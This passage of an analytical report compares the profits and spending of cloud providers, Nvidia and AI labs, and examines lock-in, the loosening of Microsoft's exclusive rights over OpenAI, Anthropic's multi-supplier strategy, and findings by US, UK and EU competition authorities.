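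The capital expenditure in the table covers each parent company as a whole. Amazon's figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on its investor call, and Alphabet's comes from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Parent's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | $75.9 billion |
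| Azure | $33.2 billion | not published | under $50 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | (no parent) |

The clouds are making much more profit than the labs. AWS and Google Cloud made a combined profit of $28.9 billion in a quarter when Anthropic, one of the two largest independent labs, made a small loss. The two clouds' combined operating income rose by $13.9 billion in a year while their revenue rose by $28.5 billion, so they kept almost half of the additional revenue. Not all of that growth came from AI.

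In the three months to October 26, 2025, Nvidia reported operating income of $36.0 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, of which $51.2 billion came from data centres. AWS and Google Cloud together had operating income of $15.0 billion in nearly the same period. If Azure's margin matched that of AWS, the three clouds made about $23 billion, and Nvidia made over 50% more than all three combined. On the same assumption, the clouds made about $42 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia had made a year earlier. But Nvidia was still growing at the start of 2026, so the clouds had not necessarily overtaken it.

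Nvidia leads partly because it records its profit when it sells a chip, while the cloud company that buys the chip earns its money back over several years of renting it out. Nvidia's profits therefore come first during a building boom, and the cloud companies' profits could catch up when building slows, provided the chips stay in use long enough. For 2025 at least, the claim was right about profit if the cloud companies are compared only with the AI labs, but wrong if Nvidia is included.

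### Whether the spending will pay off

The three companies look much weaker when measured by free cash flow. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft did better, as *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports that its operations generated $58.0 billion that quarter, which would have left at least $8 billion after capital expenditure. Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, on Tully's figures, because its suppliers had bought most of the machines.

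Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it published its results, even though AWS had just grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). A week later, on November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, partly because of worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Investors were also worried that the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

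A good investment can have negative cash flow at first, just as a company has to pay for a profitable factory before earning anything from it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports $677 billion of such orders across its commercial business.

The value of these orders depends on whether the customers can pay for them. Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19 percent of AWS's total. Most of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn stresses, while Anthropic has to pay for capacity years ahead. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or draw on its savings, though at the end of September it held enough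 cash and short-term investments to cover that amount almost twice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the bottom tenth of the outcomes it considers possible.

AI Now argued that in a bust, cloud companies could turn AI data centres over to ordinary work and leave others with the losses. But if chips and related gear make up 80 percent of a data centre's cost, reusing the building and its power supply would recover only about a fifth of the money. Some of the chips could do other work, but customers who want to store files or run a payroll system have little use for a GPU.

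Chips also lose value quickly, although nobody knows how quickly. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. This assumption strongly affects profit. A company that spends $100 billion on chips and expects them to last six years deducts $16.7 billion a year from its operating income. If they last only three years, it must deduct $33.3 billion a year. AWS's operating income is running at about $71 billion a year, and Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres.

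Older chips have kept their value well so far. Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, and GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, but this was during a shortage. In a bust, cloud companies would be trying to rent out ageing chips as demand fell, and every month without a customer would use up part of the chips' short working life.

AI Now's claim about who would lose first is better supported. If demand fell, Anthropic could cancel its SpaceX contracts within months but would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, which carry part of the risk of owning it. This protection is limited, however, because, as Zinner points out, a contract does not ensure that the customer can pay.

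The cloud companies have made large commitments of their own. Amazon has signed $165 billion of leases that have yet to begin, according to Sean. Rijo (2026) found in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. That is more than Anthropic has promised to all its suppliers. AI Now expected cloud companies to let leases lapse in a slump, but they can do so only when the leases end.

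Circular financing would make a slump worse for Amazon and Google. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon could lose cloud revenue, the value of its Anthropic shares and part of its loans at the same time. Investment gains have already proved unreliable. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier.

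## Whether dependence on the clouds gives them lasting power

Anthropic has promised to spend enough with Amazon and Google to make both very important suppliers, but that alone does not give either company power over Anthropic. A supplier has power over a customer when switching would be difficult or expensive. Airlines spend heavily on fuel, for example, but no oil company can dictate their routes, because others sell the same fuel. A supplier's power can also be temporary. If computing capacity is scarce, cloud companies can raise prices, but only until someone builds more.

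### What makes it hard to leave

The most detailed evidence about the contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff found, with many names and details removed.

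In an exclusive contract, the lab promises to use only one cloud. Other contracts require parity between what the lab sells directly and what its partner's cloud offers. In at least one partnership, the lab in effect could not sell a new model directly to customers before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a much better version for its own service. It therefore couldn't use its best product to draw customers away from the cloud company. A promise to spend a set sum also discourages a lab from leaving, since it would have to pay both the old supplier and the new one. FTC staff raised the possibility that labs accepted longer commitments than they otherwise would have because the same deals brought them investment.

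Shares give a cloud company part of a lab's gains. To influence the lab's decisions, it also needs something like votes, a board seat or a right to be consulted. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and at least one regularly saw sensitive financial and business information. All three cloud companies also build their own models, so such information could help them compete with their partners. One company mentioned the risk of "cloning" in an internal document.

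Fees for moving data out of a cloud, known as egress fees, probably matter much less to a large lab. At an assumed fee of 5 cents a gigabyte, moving ten million gigabytes would cost $500,000. That could stop a small business from leaving, but it is tiny next to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. FTC staff listed these fees as something a lab might consider, but they based this on public comments about cloud computing in general.

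Software written for one kind of chip is a bigger obstacle. Amazon's Neuron software works only with Amazon's own AI chips, which FTC staff said customers could use only through AWS. To leave AWS, a lab that relied on those chips would have to rewrite code as well as move its data. Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips, but this ties a lab to Nvidia more than to any cloud, because many clouds rent those chips out. Google's chips were available only on Google's cloud when FTC staff wrote, but Anthropic has since arranged to get capacity on them from several companies.

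There is little direct evidence of how long it takes to move to another cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and FTC staff found a change to its public code from December 2020 labeled "move to azure". They took this to suggest that the move was still going on 17 months after the agreement. But one label on the code for an older model is weak evidence, and the change may have been routine cleanup.

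Model marketplaces, by contrast, mainly affect the labs' customers. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog each offer models from several companies through a single cloud service. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Bedrock to access the models behind its voice assistant. Labs can reach businesses that already use the cloud, while the cloud company sees which models are popular and sells its own alongside them. At least one cloud company used this information in business decisions, according to the FTC.

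A marketplace ties customers to a cloud most strongly when it is the only one that sells a particular model. Claude is available on both Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so a business that relies on it can move from AWS to Google Cloud and keep the model.

### How Microsoft's exclusive rights ended

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is the best test of these mechanisms, because it began with very strict terms and the companies have announced each major change. In January 2023, Microsoft said that Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and would run all its research, products and API services, which let other companies' software send requests to a model (Microsoft, 2023).

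| Terms announced | Where OpenAI could get new computing capacity | Where its products could run |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but Azure first |

Under the January 2025 terms, Microsoft had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to let it offer new capacity before turning to another supplier (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire reported that this allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. The AI Now Institute argued in June 2025 that, under these terms, Microsoft still had an advantage "where it matters most", in making AI models available to customers. It also thought that Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's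 plan to become a for-profit company.

Microsoft instead supported OpenAI's reorganisation that October and received a stake of roughly 27 percent. It also gave up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). The API would stay exclusive to Azure until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

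The remaining restriction still applied when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure would host any "stateless" API requests that came from the partnership, meaning requests that a model handles separately, without keeping a record of earlier ones. Amazon could therefore bring in a customer and lose some of the computing work to Microsoft. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue also covered sales made through other cloud companies.

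That arrangement lasted about two months. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud. The products would still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, subject to a total cap. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts that share at 20 percent.

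OpenAI saw the restriction to Azure as an obstacle to selling to businesses, heise online reports, and its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained about it in an April memo quoted by Index.vn. Microsoft had real power over OpenAI, because it held its customer to a condition that the customer no longer wanted. But Microsoft gave up that condition less than a year after AI Now had called it the most important part of Microsoft's advantage. AI Now's description was right about the API in June 2025 but is now out of date.

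Microsoft won concessions in return for giving up these rights. It gained a large Azure contract in October. In April it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments no longer depended on whether anyone had achieved AGI. OpenAI had also begun to look for other cloud providers before it had full permission to use them. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that it already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The changes look more like a bargain between two companies that needed each other than like OpenAI freeing itself from Microsoft.

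### How much Microsoft needs OpenAI

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. The company's filings suggest that around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

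OpenAI is a large enough customer to bargain hard, because Microsoft would struggle to replace it quickly. But OpenAI is more exposed than Microsoft, which would keep almost nine-tenths of its revenue if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI could not keep all its products running if Azure suddenly cut it off. Microsoft is also preparing to rely less on OpenAI. By June 2026 it had its own frontier models, built to compete with the most capable ones (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

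Microsoft's licence gives it another kind of power, which doesn't depend on where OpenAI rents its machines. Microsoft can evidently pursue a sale of OpenAI's technology even when OpenAI dislikes it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. The talks annoyed OpenAI, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*.

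### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic spreads its work among competing suppliers, using software it built over several years to assign tasks to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that this keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. The software also weakens the technical lock-in that worried FTC staff, because Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to move between chips.

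Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any of this has happened. Having several suppliers wouldn't help Anthropic much if all of them ran short of chips at once.

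Anthropic also plans to lease equipment in data centres that partners run, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. It expects the plan to account for a growing share of its investment in compute. Anthropic will still owe rent for years and rely on others to run the buildings, but the builders and equipment owners need not be cloud companies. That makes it harder for the big three to keep Anthropic's business simply because they own data centres.

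Few customers could match Anthropic's freedom to move. A small start-up can't spend years writing software for four kinds of chip, or persuade somebody to build a data centre for it. Anthropic's case is therefore good evidence only about the largest labs.

### What competition authorities found

FTC staff found an internal document in which one cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs and getting steep discounts. In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods but couldn't commit to long contracts. This evidence suggests the shortage hurt small customers most, while the largest could bargain even when chips were scarce.

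The FTC's chair at the time, Lina Khan, said the study showed that partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need, PYMNTS reported. The staff were more cautious, writing that they had not carried out a formal legal or economic analysis and that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. The companies' documents also dated from no later than September 2024, before any of the changes that loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI.

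Two Republican commissioners supported publication but objected to the section about possible future harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. This finding leaves open whether their influence harms competition or will last.

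Reactions outside the FTC were also divided. The Lexington Institute dismissed the study as a "nothing-burger" in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*. This goes too far, given the parity rules and discounts the documents revealed. By August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy*, considered the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the whole cloud market for 21 months and concluded that competition is "not working well" (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). National Technology News reported in *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* that AWS and Microsoft together received as much as 70 percent of British customers' cloud spending. The CMA also found technical and commercial barriers to switching providers, and concluded that Microsoft's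 software licensing made it harder for AWS and Google to compete.

This is stronger evidence of lock-in than the FTC's, but it concerns cloud customers in general, and much of the problem could have existed without generative AI. The licensing finding is also a reason not to treat the big three as a single bloc, since Microsoft's practices hurt the other two.

In July 2025, the CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules designed for each company. They did not recommend this for Google. The decision did not impose the new rules. Computer Weekly reported that the CMA's board expected to consider the recommendation in early 2026, and the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* describes the agency as reviewing its options.

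In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither service met the law's usual size thresholds. The law places extra duties on gatekeepers, which are large platforms that many businesses need in order to reach customers. Opening the investigations was not a finding against either company, and the Commission aimed to decide within about a year.

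### Whether the partnerships help competition

Ferguson also thought that AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant. The partnerships can add to that challenge. Training a leading model costs more than most new companies can raise, and Microsoft's money and computers helped OpenAI compete with Google, which already had both. Without such deals, Google might have faced fewer serious rivals in AI.

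The cloud companies had their own reasons to make these deals. One warned internally that waiting for its own models to mature risked missing the chance to develop important technology. A lab with something that several cloud companies want can make them compete for it. This supports Copenhagen Economics' argument that buyers have real alternatives, at least when the buyer is a leading lab. The steep discounts are particularly good evidence, because a seller with scarce goods has little reason to cut prices for a customer who cannot go elsewhere.

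But a partnership can help a lab challenge Google while making Microsoft stronger. Ferguson himself wanted the FTC to make sure that large companies did not blunt a competitive threat by controlling AI innovators. The three companies could also compete more with one another and still all keep smaller cloud sellers out. The defence is stronger against the claim that the labs are captive than against the claim that the big three remain hard to challenge.

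### Cheaper models and the demand for compute

Open-weight models give customers another way to avoid dependence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, so anyone with suitable machines can run the model. A business that uses an open DeepSeek model can move it to another cloud, or to its own servers, without DeepSeek's permission. If such models are also cheap to run, the business needs fewer machines and has more suppliers to choose from.

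AI Now argues that DeepSeek did not weaken the cloud companies. DeepSeek's reasoning models still perform better when they use more computing on each question, and progress at the leading edge remains expensive. AI Now also cites a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of one of OpenAI's, in which case the cheap model depended on an expensive one. Finally, it argues that cheaper AI would raise total demand for compute, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

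Total compute is the compute per answer times the number of answers. Suppose a new model needs only a tenth as much compute per answer. Total compute then doubles if people ask for 20 times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many. Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on how strongly people respond to lower costs. AI Now's main support for it is a prediction by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that use would "skyrocket". He had an obvious interest in saying so, although demand for compute has grown quickly since.

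Even a large rise in demand does not show that the big three are entrenched, because other companies may supply it. If demand doubled from 100 units to 200 while the big three's sales rose from 55 units to 90, their share would fall from 55 to 45 percent and their rivals' sales would more than double. Cloud spending grew fast in the year to September 2026, but the three companies' combined share did not rise. High demand can attract competitors, as it did when Anthropic turned to SpaceX.

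AI Now argues more convincingly that if models become cheap and interchangeable, the advantage would pass to companies that already have popular products to put them in. This advantage could outlast a chip shortage, because people rarely change the software that their whole workplace uses. But it would not necessarily strengthen the cloud businesses. AI Now's own examples include Meta, which can use AI to improve its advertising but doesn't sell cloud services. The link between products and cloud is clearest at Microsoft, which, according to AI Now, sells extra security features that require a premium Azure subscription.
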